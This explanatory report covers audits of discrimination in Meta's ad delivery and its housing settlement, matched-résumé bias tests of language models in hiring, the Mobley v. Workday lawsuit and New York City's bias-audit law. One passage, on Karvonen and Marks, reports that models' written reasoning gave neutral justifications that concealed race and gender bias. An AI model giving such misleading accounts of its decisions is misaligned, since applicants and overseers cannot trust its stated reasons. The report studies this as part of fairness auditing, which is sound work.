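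Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, distinguished two stages of advertising. The advertiser chooses a target audience, and Facebook then decides which members of that audience see the ad. Early criticism concerned the advertiser's choices. In 2016 ProPublica bought housing ads that excluded people with certain "ethnic affinities". Facebook later stopped offering age, gender and ZIP code targeting for housing, job and credit ads to settle lawsuits over such practices. According to Claims Journal (2022), the US Justice Department pointed out that this settlement did not cover how machine-learning algorithms delivered ads.

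Facebook holds an auction each time it has space to show someone an ad. The winner depends on the advertisers' bids and on Facebook's predictions of how people will respond. If Facebook predicts that men are more likely to click on an ad, it may show the ad mostly to men, even though the advertiser asked to reach everyone.

### Paired advertisements

Ali and colleagues ran ads at the same time with the same audience, budget and bidding instructions, changing only the content. The same users could see every ad, so the ads all faced the same competition from other advertisers. If the ads still reached different people, the cause had to be how Facebook handled their content. The researchers spent over $8,500 on hundreds of ads, with only the black-box access of an ordinary customer. European Union law now gives some researchers a way to obtain platforms' internal data.

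Facebook told advertisers how many men and women an ad had reached, but not their race, so the researchers inferred race from geography. They used North Carolina's public voter records, which include race, to upload a list containing only white voters from the regions around Raleigh and Wilmington, and only Black voters from the regions around Charlotte, Greensboro and two cities called Greenville. Facebook reported the region where people saw an ad. If 700 of 1,000 viewers were in the Raleigh and Wilmington regions, about 70% of the viewers were white. Around 10% of deliveries went to people outside these regions, whose race the researchers could not infer.

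Ali and colleagues also had to separate the effect of price. Earlier research had suggested that women cost more to reach than men, so an advertiser with little money might lose the auctions for women. They ran identical ads with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was over 55% male at very low budgets and under 45% male at high ones. A small advertiser may therefore reach fewer women without intending to. The researchers kept the budget constant in the later experiments.

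An ad's content had a much larger effect. A bodybuilding ad reached an audience that was more than 75% male, while a cosmetics ad reached one that was more than 90% female. Most of this difference came from the pictures in the ads.

To test whether Facebook was simply responding to who clicked, the researchers swapped the two pictures after six and a half hours. The audiences reversed within an hour, although men and women were clicking about as often as before. The researchers then made pictures 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square while the file still contained the image. When the ads targeted all US users, the audience was about 60% men for hidden "masculine" pictures and about 45% men for hidden "feminine" ones. Viewers could not have reacted to pictures they could not see, so Facebook's software was almost certainly classifying the image files and predicting who would be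 interested.

### Job and housing ads

Ali and colleagues advertised 11 kinds of job, each with five pictures, and linked the ads to real job listings. The audience for their lumber ads was over 90% male and over 70% white, while the audience for their janitor ads was over 65% female and over 75% Black. In the most extreme cases, the audience for supermarket cashier ads was 85% female and the audience for taxi driver ads was 75% Black.

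Housing ads showed little difference by gender but a clear one by race. White users made up an estimated 27% of the audience for luxury rentals and 49% of the audience for cheap houses to buy. This gap between ads that ran together is the evidence of skew. The 73% Black audience for luxury rentals does not prove skew by itself, since a generic ad that linked to Google had a similar audience. Black users on the list may have been easier for Facebook to match to accounts, or may have been online more often that day.

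The housing experiment measured racial differences more reliably than the job experiment. The researchers ran each housing ad twice, reversing which regions supplied the white and the Black voters, so that regional differences would not look like racial ones. They ran the job ads with only one arrangement of regions, so if people around Raleigh were more interested in forestry work than people around Charlotte, the lumber ads would have appeared to favour white users. The gender results do not have this weakness.

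Ali and colleagues did not claim that all lumber ads reach mostly white men, or that every skewed audience should be corrected. A cosmetics ad that reaches mostly women is unlikely to break the law, but a skewed audience for a job or housing ad might, because US law prohibits discrimination in marketing jobs and housing.

### Similar jobs at different employers

In *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) paired ads for similar jobs at employers whose workforces differed. They designed this comparison to rule out differences in skills as an explanation, because Facebook's defenders could still reply that more men than women have the skills for lumber work.

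Suppose two companies want delivery drivers with the same licence and experience, but one has mostly male drivers and the other mostly female. If Facebook shows the first company's ad mainly to men and the second's mainly to women, qualifications cannot explain the difference, and the platform is reproducing the gender makeup of each company's existing workforce.

The design does not rule out that women are more interested in the second company's ad and so more likely to click on it, in which case Facebook's prediction would be accurate. But a qualified man who never sees the ad cannot show interest in it, so even an accurate prediction can deprive him of a chance of a job. In a later paper from the same group, *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) write that studies of job and education ads found skew that may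 violate anti-discrimination law.

### The 2022 settlement

The US Department of Housing and Urban Development accused Facebook of housing discrimination in March 2019, a few days before Ali and colleagues published their results. Their study was relevant to two of Facebook's defences. The company had said the department had "no evidence" that Facebook's delivery system discriminated, and had argued in another lawsuit that advertisers were "wholly responsible for deciding where, how, and when to publish their ads". The experiments contradicted this argument, because the researchers had requested the same audience every time and their ads had reached very different ones.

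The Justice Department took over the case and filed a complaint on 21 June 2022, and the court approved a settlement six days later. Under the terms listed in the department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms*, Meta paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the Fair Housing Act. It also had to stop using a tool called Special Ad Audience for housing ads, in which an outside audit had found demographic bias, and build a new Variance Reduction System to correct the delivery of housing ads. In the agreement (U.S. Department of Justice, 2022), Meta denied any wrongdoing. Meta also said it would use the system for job and credit ads, which the settlement did not require.

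### How the system measures and corrects an audience

The settlement compares two groups of people. The eligible audience is everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and has seen any ad on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days. The actual audience is the people who saw this particular ad. Both comparisons count impressions, where one impression is one showing of an ad to one person. For each ad:

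variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |share of eligible impressions − share of the ad's impressions|

Meta calculates the variance separately for sex (two groups) and for estimated race (four groups: African American, Hispanic, white and other). The variance is the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match.

Suppose women account for half of the eligible impressions, and a housing ad receives 2,000 impressions, 1,300 of them from women. Women then make up 65% of the delivered audience and men 35%.

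variance = ½ × (|0.50 − 0.65| + |0.50 − 0.35|) = 0.15, or 15%

Meta would have to move 300 impressions from women to men for a perfect match. Moving 100 would reduce the variance to 10%, and moving 200 would reduce it to 5%.

If half the people in the eligible audience are women, but each woman saw 300 ads of all kinds last month and each man saw 200, women account for 60% of the eligible impressions. The same housing ad then has a variance of only 5%, while an ad shown equally to men and women has a variance of 10%. The baseline therefore carries over any imbalance in how often Meta shows ads to each group.

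Imana and colleagues explain that Meta ranks the ads in an auction by total value, which is the bid multiplied by the predicted chance that the user will respond, plus a score for the ad's quality. Meta normally sets the bid itself, within the advertiser's budget. To make its corrections, the Variance Reduction System periodically measures the variance and applies a multiplier to the bid, making the ad more or less likely to win.

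In a hypothetical auction to show an ad to a man, a housing ad that has so far gone mostly to women has a bid of $1.00, a predicted response rate of 2% and a quality score of 0.01. Its total value is 1.00 × 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.030, so it loses to a rival ad with a total value of 0.034. If the system multiplies the housing ad's bid by 1.3, its total value rises to 0.036 and it wins.

The part of the system that chooses the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and the latest variance measurement, but not the user's sex or race. It predicts whether a higher or lower bid will reduce the variance. Meta takes sex from users' profiles and estimates race from surname and ZIP code, adding random noise to protect privacy. It does not tell advertisers about the adjustments or what they cost.

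### Thresholds and the outside reviewer

A letter to the court from the U.S. Department of Justice (2023) sets out the targets that Meta and the government agreed on in January 2023. The targets set what percentage of housing ads must stay within a variance of 10%, and what percentage within 5%. They rose in three steps during 2023. The last column of the table gives the results from *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), a report by Guidehouse, the consulting firm that reviewed Meta's compliance.

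| Housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions | Target for April 2023 | Target for December 2023 | Result for May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, variance of 10% or less | 82.6% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, variance of 5% or less | 73.2% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, variance of 10% or less | 72.2% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, variance of 5% or less | 54.3% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta also met a second, slightly lower set of targets, which covered all housing ads with at least 300 impressions. The final targets still let 19% of the larger ads exceed a 10% variance by race and set no limit on how far those ads could exceed it.

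Meta proposed and pays Guidehouse, which the settlement calls an independent third party, so this is a commissioned audit. Guidehouse had more protection than most commissioned auditors. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's announcement, the department had to consent to the firm's appointment, and Meta had to provide any information necessary to verify compliance, with the court deciding disputes.

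Meta gave Guidehouse totals for each ad. Guidehouse recalculated the variances from these totals and got the same percentages as Meta. This shows that Meta did its arithmetic correctly, but if Meta had miscounted the impressions, Guidehouse would have reproduced the error.

Guidehouse also built an artificial dataset to check the earlier steps, such as how Meta samples the eligible audience. It found that the results were sensitive to how certain Meta must be of a person's race before counting that person in a group. Meta used a probability of 50%, which Guidehouse considered reasonable. Meta also left out some impressions, for example when it did not know a user's sex, but Guidehouse concluded that these were too few to change the outcome. Imana and colleagues object that Guidehouse ran no test ads and received no information about costs.

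### The 2025 re-evaluation

Imana and colleagues carried out the first independent test of the system on real ads. Meta requires advertisers to declare housing ads, and the researchers inferred from public statements that this declaration turns the system on. Leaving a real housing ad undeclared would have broken Meta's rules, but as far as they knew, Meta did not reject other ads declared as housing. They therefore ran ads for a hair product, golf, two universities, insurance and a financial product, each once declared as housing and once undeclared.

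Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The researchers drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black men, Black women, white men and white women. They gave the two copies separate random audiences so that the copies would not bid against each other. With three repetitions for each ad, they had 18 pairs that measured race and 18 that measured sex.

The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 pairs without the label and below 10% in all 18 with it, including 15 where it was below 5%. The variance by sex was already below 5% in 15 of 18 pairs without the label, so there was less to correct.

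These figures depend on an estimated baseline. The researchers could not see the eligible shares that Meta uses, so they used the average audience of the labelled ads instead. Labelled ads will tend to be close to their own average, so the experiment is good evidence that the system makes the audiences of different ads more alike, but weaker evidence that it brings them to the level the settlement requires.

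The labelled ads reached 9.82% fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02%. These are largely the same finding, since reaching 9.82% fewer people for the same money raises the cost per person by about 11%. Imana and colleagues conclude that Meta passed the cost of the correction on to advertisers. Competition from other advertisers may have differed between audiences, which makes the result for any one pair less reliable than the average.

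Some of the people the system should help may also have lost out. For the hair product, which the researchers expected to reach mostly Black women, the label reduced the number of people reached in both groups in four of six pairs. Critics call this levelling down, because it makes access more equal by giving everybody less. The variance formula cannot detect it because it uses only each group's share of the impressions, not the total.

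The system changed the hair-product ad's audience much less when the researchers labelled it as a job or credit ad than when they labelled it as a housing ad. Black users made up 43–44% of the audience with the housing label, 55–60% with a job or credit label, and 60–65% with no label. Meta had extended the system to jobs and credit voluntarily, without the thresholds that the settlement set for housing. The evidence is limited to one ad and three repetitions, but it suggests that the binding targets made a difference.

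### What the targets leave out

Meta could meet the settlement's targets in ways that would help few people. Imana and colleagues give the example of a housing ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If the eligible impressions are evenly divided between men and women, the variance is zero, even though only one woman has seen the ad. The researchers recommend counting people instead of impressions.

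The targets also treat all ads above the minimum size alike, whether they have a thousand impressions or a million. To see how much this could matter, the researchers examined about 33,000 political ads, because Meta publishes spending and impressions for those. The largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of all impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 10% target for race by correcting only the smaller 81%, leaving most impressions uncorrected. The researchers did not find that Meta had done this. They suggested setting separate targets for small and large advertisers and asking the reviewer to check which ads missed the thresholds.

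The researchers also tested a simpler correction. They ran four $5 campaigns, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, instead of one $20 campaign with the housing label. In the vast majority of 36 comparisons, splitting the budget reached more people in each group at a lower cost per person. Most advertisers could not do this themselves because they don't know the race of the people in their audience, and the settlement bars Meta from offering housing advertisers such targeting. Meta could do it for them with the estimates it already makes. Equal budgets do not guarantee equal impressions, so the researchers offered this as proof that a cheaper correction was possible, not as a finished design.

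*Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery* (Ebadolahi, 2025), an explainer for the non-profit Upturn, proposes a different remedy. Platforms would ask users which job, housing and credit ads they want to see, and use the answers instead of predicting what is relevant to them. A woman who wanted lumber work could then ask to see ads for it.

### The end of the term

Meta's obligation to meet the thresholds and submit to outside review was due to end when the settlement expired on 27 June 2026. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since then, or whether its housing ads would still meet the targets. Outsiders could partly answer this by repeating the 2025 experiment, which requires only an advertiser's account, a public voter list and $20 for each ad. If the housing label no longer made audiences more alike, that would be strong evidence that Meta had switched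 off or weakened the correction.

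## Hiring with language models: tests with matched résumés

Facebook's advertising system affects who hears about a job, and some employers then use large language models, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to read applicants' résumés and score or rank the candidates. Outsiders can rarely examine an employer's screening software, but anyone can send résumés to the model it may be built on. Researchers have therefore adapted the field test in which employers received equivalent résumés under different names. In a matched-résumé test, they give a model copies of an application that differ only in the name or another sign of the applicant's group, and compare the answers.

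### Building a test

For *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) took 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four pairs of candidates for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers gave fourteen models the same prompt, which told the model to act as a hiring manager, read one advertisement and one profile, and answer only "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a phone interview.

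A language model can give different answers to the same question, so random variation in a single run may look like an effect of the name. Gao and colleagues turned off the setting that adds randomness. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) instead repeated some prompts to measure how much the answers varied.

The choice of names can reverse the result of a résumé test. *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (2024) is an early test of three models that convert texts into lists of numbers, so that software can find the résumés most similar to a job description. Wilson and Caliskan put different first names on 554 résumés and checked whose résumés were in the most similar 10%. White names had a significant advantage in 85.1% of tests and Black names in 8.6%. But the White names were about 5.5 times as common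 as the Black names in a large collection of text, roughly in line with the US population. When they used White names that were as rare as the Black ones, Black names had the advantage in 51.9% of tests and White names in 22.2%.

The first set of names is closer to what an employer would receive, but the second better separates race from familiarity. The 85.1% figure is the share of tests in which White names did significantly better, and does not measure how much better they did.

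Researchers also have to decide whether the model should score candidates one at a time or compare them. Two versions of a résumé often get the same score, which can hide a slight preference. A direct comparison reveals that preference, but the order of the résumés can then affect the answer. If a model picks whichever résumé comes first 70% of the time, and the man's always comes first, the man will win 70% of the comparisons even if gender has no effect on the model's choices. Researchers can avoid this by showing each pair in both orders.

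Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, asked four models about 210 résumés in six ways, including requests for pass/fail decisions, scores and rankings. The order in which two résumés appeared significantly affected which one a model chose, while names made little or no difference. Scores generally reflected changes in qualifications better than pass/fail answers did.

Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, let models decline to choose between equally qualified candidates, but the models did not reliably decline. If a model has to choose, it should pick candidates from each group about half the time. Choosing at random would also pass that test, so the researchers added pairs in which one candidate had more of the relevant qualifications. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the better candidate in 96% of these pairs, but many models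 could not do so consistently.

### When a significant gap is small

Suppose a model has to choose between a man's and a woman's version of a résumé in 1,000 pairs, and picks the woman's in 560. The woman's share is 0.56. If the model had no preference, the share would vary around 0.5 by chance, with a standard error of:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 1,000) ≈ 0.016

The difference of 0.06 is about 3.8 standard errors. Chance would produce a difference at least this large, in either direction, less than once in 5,000 tests.

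This calculation assumes the pairs are independent. If the researcher made them by putting ten pairs of names on each of 100 résumés, the model might always make the same choice for a given résumé. The test would then contain only 100 independent observations, the standard error would be 0.05, and the difference would be 1.2 standard errors. Gao and colleagues used each advertisement four times, so they also calculated their results with each advertisement as a single observation.

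Testing many models also makes a false alarm more likely. If 14 unbiased models each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 51%. Gao and colleagues found significant gaps in favour of Black candidates in nine models, but two of these gaps were no longer significant under a stricter threshold that allowed for the number of tests.

A statistically significant gap may still affect few applicants. If one group were favored in 50.5% of 100,000 independent pairs, that share would be more than three standard errors from one half. In Gao and colleagues' test of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2023, the two candidates got different answers in only 1,396 of 24,024 pairs. The White candidate got the "yes" in 953 of these and the Black candidate in 443. White candidates were favored in 68% of these disagreements, but their advantage across all pairs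 was (953 − 443)/24,024, or about 2.1 percentage points. An earlier field experiment with about 83,000 applications to large US companies found a similar gap among human recruiters, which Gao and colleagues give as 1.6 points and Keita and colleagues as 2.1.

How much a difference in scores affects candidates depends on the employer's cutoff. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score about 361,000 fictional résumés from 0 to 100. They assigned names and qualifications at random instead of matching pairs, so that differences in qualifications would average out. Black men scored 0.30 points lower than comparable White men. With a cutoff of 80, which about 35% of candidates reached, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to pass than White men, and Black women were 1.7 percentage points more likely.

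If 35% of White men passed, the rates would be 33.6% for Black men and 36.7% for Black women, the most successful group. Dividing the rate for Black men by the rate for Black women gives an impact ratio of 0.92. US regulators' "four-fifths rule" treats a ratio below 0.8 as particularly concerning. But many employers might use the same model. In VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), An and colleagues estimated that the effect could reach about 150,000 Black men in the US labour force, even if employers used such tools only for entry-level jobs.

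### Why the studies disagree

*Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (Gaebler, Goel and colleagues, 2024) used real applications from 801 people seeking teaching jobs in a Texas school district. It first compared selection rates, as New York City's law on hiring tools requires. The racial group that did better depended on the cutoff, and any gap could have reflected real differences in qualifications.

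The researchers made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of four racial groups and two genders. They changed names, pronouns and other clues in the résumés and interview transcripts, and checked that the models usually recognised the intended group. For GPT-3.5, neither rewording the prompts nor adding an instruction to follow anti-discrimination rules changed the overall pattern.

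| Study | Applications | Model's task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson and Caliskan | 554 résumés with different first names | Find résumés similar to a job description | White names usually ahead, but Black names ahead more often when names were equally common |
| Gaebler and colleagues | 801 real applications, each in eight versions | Score from 1 to 5 | Women moderately ahead of men; minority candidates generally ahead of White ones |
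| An and colleagues | About 361,000 fictional résumés | Score from 0 to 100 | Women ahead by 0.45 points; Black men 0.30 points behind White men |
| Gao and colleagues | 24,024 Black–White pairs per model | Yes or no to an interview | White candidates 2.1 points ahead with GPT-3.5; no clear gap, or Black candidates up to 3.0 points ahead, with later models |
| Keita and colleagues | 2,484 résumés, each in 12 versions | Estimate a salary | Men's estimates 0.98–2.82% higher |

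The results disagree partly because the models differ. In Gao and colleagues' test, GPT-3.5 was the only model that significantly favoured White candidates and the only one that significantly favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, which OpenAI released in March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender. Gao and colleagues suspect that developers' efforts to correct the older bias first overshot and then improved, but they did not test this.

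The age of the model cannot explain all the differences in results, because three of the studies in the table had GPT-3.5 score or select candidates and still disagreed. It favoured White people and men in one, women and minority candidates in another, and women but not Black men in the third. OpenAI released several versions under that name, which may be part of the reason, but *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* describes two studies of the same version, one of which found extensive racial and gender bias while the other found none. The researchers' methods must therefore matter too.

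The task is one likely reason. A model could invite more women to interviews and still give them lower salary estimates, perhaps because its training data contain many accounts of women being paid less. Wording may also matter. Keita and colleagues described men with words such as "decisive" and women with words such as "empathetic". They then used the same descriptions for both on 300 résumés. A man's name, title and pronouns still raised the salary estimate in three of four models told to act as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one of four told to act as a senior expert. Part of the original gap was therefore a response to the descriptions. Real résumés may contain similar differences in wording, which a test that changes only names would miss.

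### Testing a model or a product

A test of a language model on its own is weak evidence about an employer's product, which has its own prompts and cutoffs and may leave the final choice to a recruiter. One employer might reject everyone who scores below 80, while another uses the same scores only to decide which applications to read first. A product might also remove names before sending résumés to the model, so a bias found by changing names might not affect its applicants.

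Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tried to make the test more realistic. With simple prompts that warned against bias, the models showed almost none. The researchers then added details such as the company's name, location and culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Despite the warnings, gaps in interview rates were then as large as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. A simple test can therefore understate the bias of a product that uses the same model.

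Removing names did not eliminate the bias, because mentioning a college such as Morehouse, which has mostly Black students, was enough to bias the results. The models' written reasoning gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias. Karvonen and Marks reduced every gap to less than 2.5 points by neutralising the models' internal representations of race and gender, a method that requires white-box access.

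Some products write summaries for recruiters instead of scoring candidates. *Bias in the Tails* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly one million such summaries. The facts stayed largely the same when the name changed, but the evaluative language varied slightly, mostly in unusually positive or negative summaries. An auditor who compared only group averages could miss these differences.

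*A Brave New World of Hiring* (Avery, Ip and colleagues, 2026) studied a commercial product that assessed real applicants for technology jobs, using interviews rather than résumés. The product and professional recruiters evaluated the same 1,019 interviews. The share of women was over 10 percentage points higher on the product's shortlists than on the recruiters', and the share of people from underrepresented racial minorities was over 7 points higher.

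That comparison alone does not show whether the product or the recruiters were biased, because the applicants were not matched. But the product's scores were at least twice as good at predicting the applicants' careers a year later, which suggests that the recruiters had underrated some good candidates. This evidence is imperfect because other employers' biases also affect who gets a job.

Regulators can sometimes examine products from the inside. The UK Information Commissioner's Office audited companies that supply AI for recruitment and made almost 300 recommendations, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). The problems it reported included filters based on protected characteristics and software that guessed people's gender or ethnicity. Outsiders could not have found these problems by testing only the underlying language model.

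### Mobley v. Workday

A lawsuit can also force a company to hand over records that outsiders could not otherwise get. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal case in California, job applicants allege that Workday's screening software discriminates by race, sex, age and disability. The original plaintiff says the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs (Hale, 2026, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*). In June 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the discrimination claims (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*).

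The plaintiffs now want to sue on behalf of large groups of applicants across the country. Workday opposed this on 10 November, and Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday says it made none of the hiring decisions, and that two different companies built the three disputed features using different data. It adds that each employer chooses whether to switch the features on and how to configure them. If this is right, no test of a single language model could show how Workday's software treats applicants in general.

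More than 15,000 people have joined the age discrimination claim, but Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored the overwhelming majority of them. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the records Workday handed over did not include ages, and that the expert gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

Workday adds that applicants reported rejection or silence both from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This is weak evidence that the features made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. A better comparison would use rejection rates for similar applicants of different ages. The court has not ruled on these arguments and will hold a hearing on 9 March 2027.

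Access to a company's records may therefore not settle the question if nobody recorded the right information. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026) recommends that employers log which AI tools evaluated each application, and at what stage. An expert with such a log and the applicants' ages could at least establish whom the software scored and whether older applicants did worse.

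## New York City: a law that requires bias audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144 of 2021 prohibits employers and employment agencies from using certain hiring and promotion tools in the city unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish some figures every year. In the Workday case, by contrast, the plaintiffs are relying on a court to obtain records of how software treated job applicants.

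The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the department proposed rules in September 2022, published a second version in December and held a public hearing on each. Enforcement began on 5 July 2023. *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*, a comment from the research institute Data & Society, describes the law as one of the first in the world to require independent bias audits of algorithms.

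### Which tools and auditors the law covers

DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide to the law, says the law applies to tools that use machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and "substantially" assist or replace human judgement in an employment decision. Early screening counts as an employment decision, but searching a résumé bank for people to invite to apply does not, because those people have not yet applied for a specific job.

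A tool "substantially" assists a decision if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgement, according to *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a client note from the law firm DLA Piper.

Suppose two employers buy the same scoring software. The first rejects everyone who scores below 60, so it needs an audit. At the second, a recruiter gives the score the same weight as experience and references, so the employer can argue that it doesn't need one, even though a low score still hurts applicants. Each employer decides for itself whether it needs an audit, at least until the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) challenges the decision.

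The law bars auditors who work for the employer or the vendor, who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a significant financial interest in either company. But a vendor may hire an auditor to examine its own product and let its customers rely on the result, so the law's "independent" audits are usually commissioned.

DCWP keeps no list of approved auditors. A member of the public objected to this in a comment on *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, DCWP's web page for the draft rules. The commenter pointed out that auditors also have economic interests and may favour large clients, and that auditors in finance have to follow rules themselves.

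Employers must also tell candidates who live in the city about the tool, and what it assesses, at least ten business days before using it. NYU Langone Health, a hospital network that had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 posts in a year, commented that this wait would prolong staff shortages. DCWP's guide removes most of the problem by allowing a general notice on the employer's website, so an employer waits ten business days once instead of for every vacancy.

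### Impact ratios and the four-fifths rule

For a tool that selects or rejects candidates, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate and compares it with the highest one:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the group selected most often

If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.5 and 0.4. Dividing each rate by the higher one gives an impact ratio of 1 for men and 0.8 for women. The auditor calculates these ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, and may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

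Under the four-fifths rule, as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues explain in *Auditing the Audits* (2025), US federal agencies generally treat an impact ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal law on job discrimination, has called the rule "merely a rule of thumb", and it does not settle whether an employer broke the law.

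Local Law 144 sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can keep using a tool with a ratio of 0.3 as long as it publishes a summary of the audit. The summary must include the date of the audit, the source of the data, the number of candidates of unknown race or sex, and the figures for each group. Other laws still forbid discrimination, but the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) does not enforce them and passes discrimination complaints to the city's Commission on Human Rights.

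An impact ratio also doesn't show the size of the gap between groups. Selection rates of 4% and 5% give a ratio of 0.8, and so do rates of 80% and 100%, although the gap is 1 percentage point in the first case and 20 in the second. The ratio can also depend on which outcome the auditor counts. If software that detects plagiarism flags 2% of one group and 4% of another, the group flagged less often gets an impact ratio of 0.5, even though it is better off. If the auditor counts the people cleared instead, the rates are 98% and 96%, and the lower ratio is 0.98. Gerchick and colleagues found audits of two such tools and excluded them from their analysis of impact ratios.

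Many tools give candidates a score, and the employer chooses the cutoff. For these tools, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for everyone in the data. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the selection rates are 15% for men and 5% for women, a ratio of 0.33. Holistic AI, a company that carries out these audits, warned DCWP before the rules were final that some distributions of scores could make this measure misleading.

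Even an accurate ratio does not show why one group did worse. The groups may have had different qualifications, a possibility that a matched-résumé test rules out. The ratios also cover only race and sex, so a Local Law 144 audit would not detect the age discrimination that the plaintiffs allege against Workday. Groves and colleagues found that industry lobbying had influenced both this narrow focus and the definition of a covered tool, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary of their study of the law.

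### The audits employers published

Gerchick and colleagues tried to collect every audit published under the law between July 2023 and early November 2024. This took six researchers hundreds of hours, because the city kept no central collection of them and employers put the audits in different places on their websites. Some employers or auditors replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the researchers had properly saved it.

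The researchers found 44 reports containing 116 audits, carried out by 11 firms. They counted the results for each tool as a separate audit, or for each combination of tool and job if the report named a job. They found audits for about 2% of the Fortune 500, a list of the largest US companies, while an industry report had found that more than 98% of those companies used software to manage applications. The gap between these figures overstates the likely number of violations, since such software does not always score candidates and some of the companies may not hire in New York.

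At least one impact ratio was below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, rather than by sex alone. The researchers also counted each audit's comparisons by sex, by race and by both together as separate sets of results, and found a ratio below 0.8 in 23% of the sets. In 41% of those low-ratio sets, a non-White group's rate was less than four-fifths of a White group's. The rest showed no clear pattern.

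An audit can contain 23 impact ratios, covering two sexes, seven racial or ethnic categories and 14 combinations of the two. Some will be low by chance, so these results don't show that half of the tools discriminate. Suppose a tool tends to select half of every group, and one group has only 30 applicants. About one time in ten, the tool will select fewer than 12 of them, which puts the group's selection rate below 0.4 and its impact ratio below 0.8.

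The earlier study *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) gives a more favourable figure for the same reason. It examined 386 impact ratios from 13 audit reports and found that 96% were above 0.8, as Gerchick and colleagues report. This is compatible with the 53% figure. If each audit contained 20 ratios, each with an independent 4% chance of being below 0.8, 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. A vendor and a critic could therefore quote different figures and both be accurate.

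Auditors also calculated the ratios differently. By the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one that did. This happened when the auditor used a comparison group that did not have the highest selection rate. In one audit, the auditor seems to have ignored very small groups when choosing the comparison group but still reported a ratio for one of them.

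### Borrowed data and random numbers

An employer that reads "bias audit" on a vendor's website may assume that the figures describe its own hiring, but the law lets auditors pool data from several employers. An employer can rely on a pooled audit if it contributed some data or is using the tool for the first time. The employers in the pool need not have been filling similar jobs. This invented example shows what pooling can hide:

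| | Men selected | Women selected | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 400 of 1,000 (40%) | 1.00 |
| Employer B | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 0.50 |
| Both together | 450 of 1,100 (41%) | 425 of 1,100 (39%) | 0.94 |

Employer B can publish the figure of 0.94 even though women who apply there are half as likely as men to get through. The two employers may even use the same software with different cutoffs. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of a published audit's data came from the employer that posted it.

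They also found identical results in audits posted by different employers, including the airline JetBlue, the drug company Pfizer and the retailer Burlington. DCI Consulting Group had carried out these audits, which covered tools from HireVue. Pooling is legal and would plausibly explain the identical results, but it is not clear from the reports whether the data were pooled.

If there is too little real data for a "statistically significant" audit, the auditor can use test data instead. DCWP has not defined statistical significance and sets no requirements for the test data, except that the summary must explain its source. About 16% of the reports used test data, 75% used data from real hiring, and the rest were unclear.

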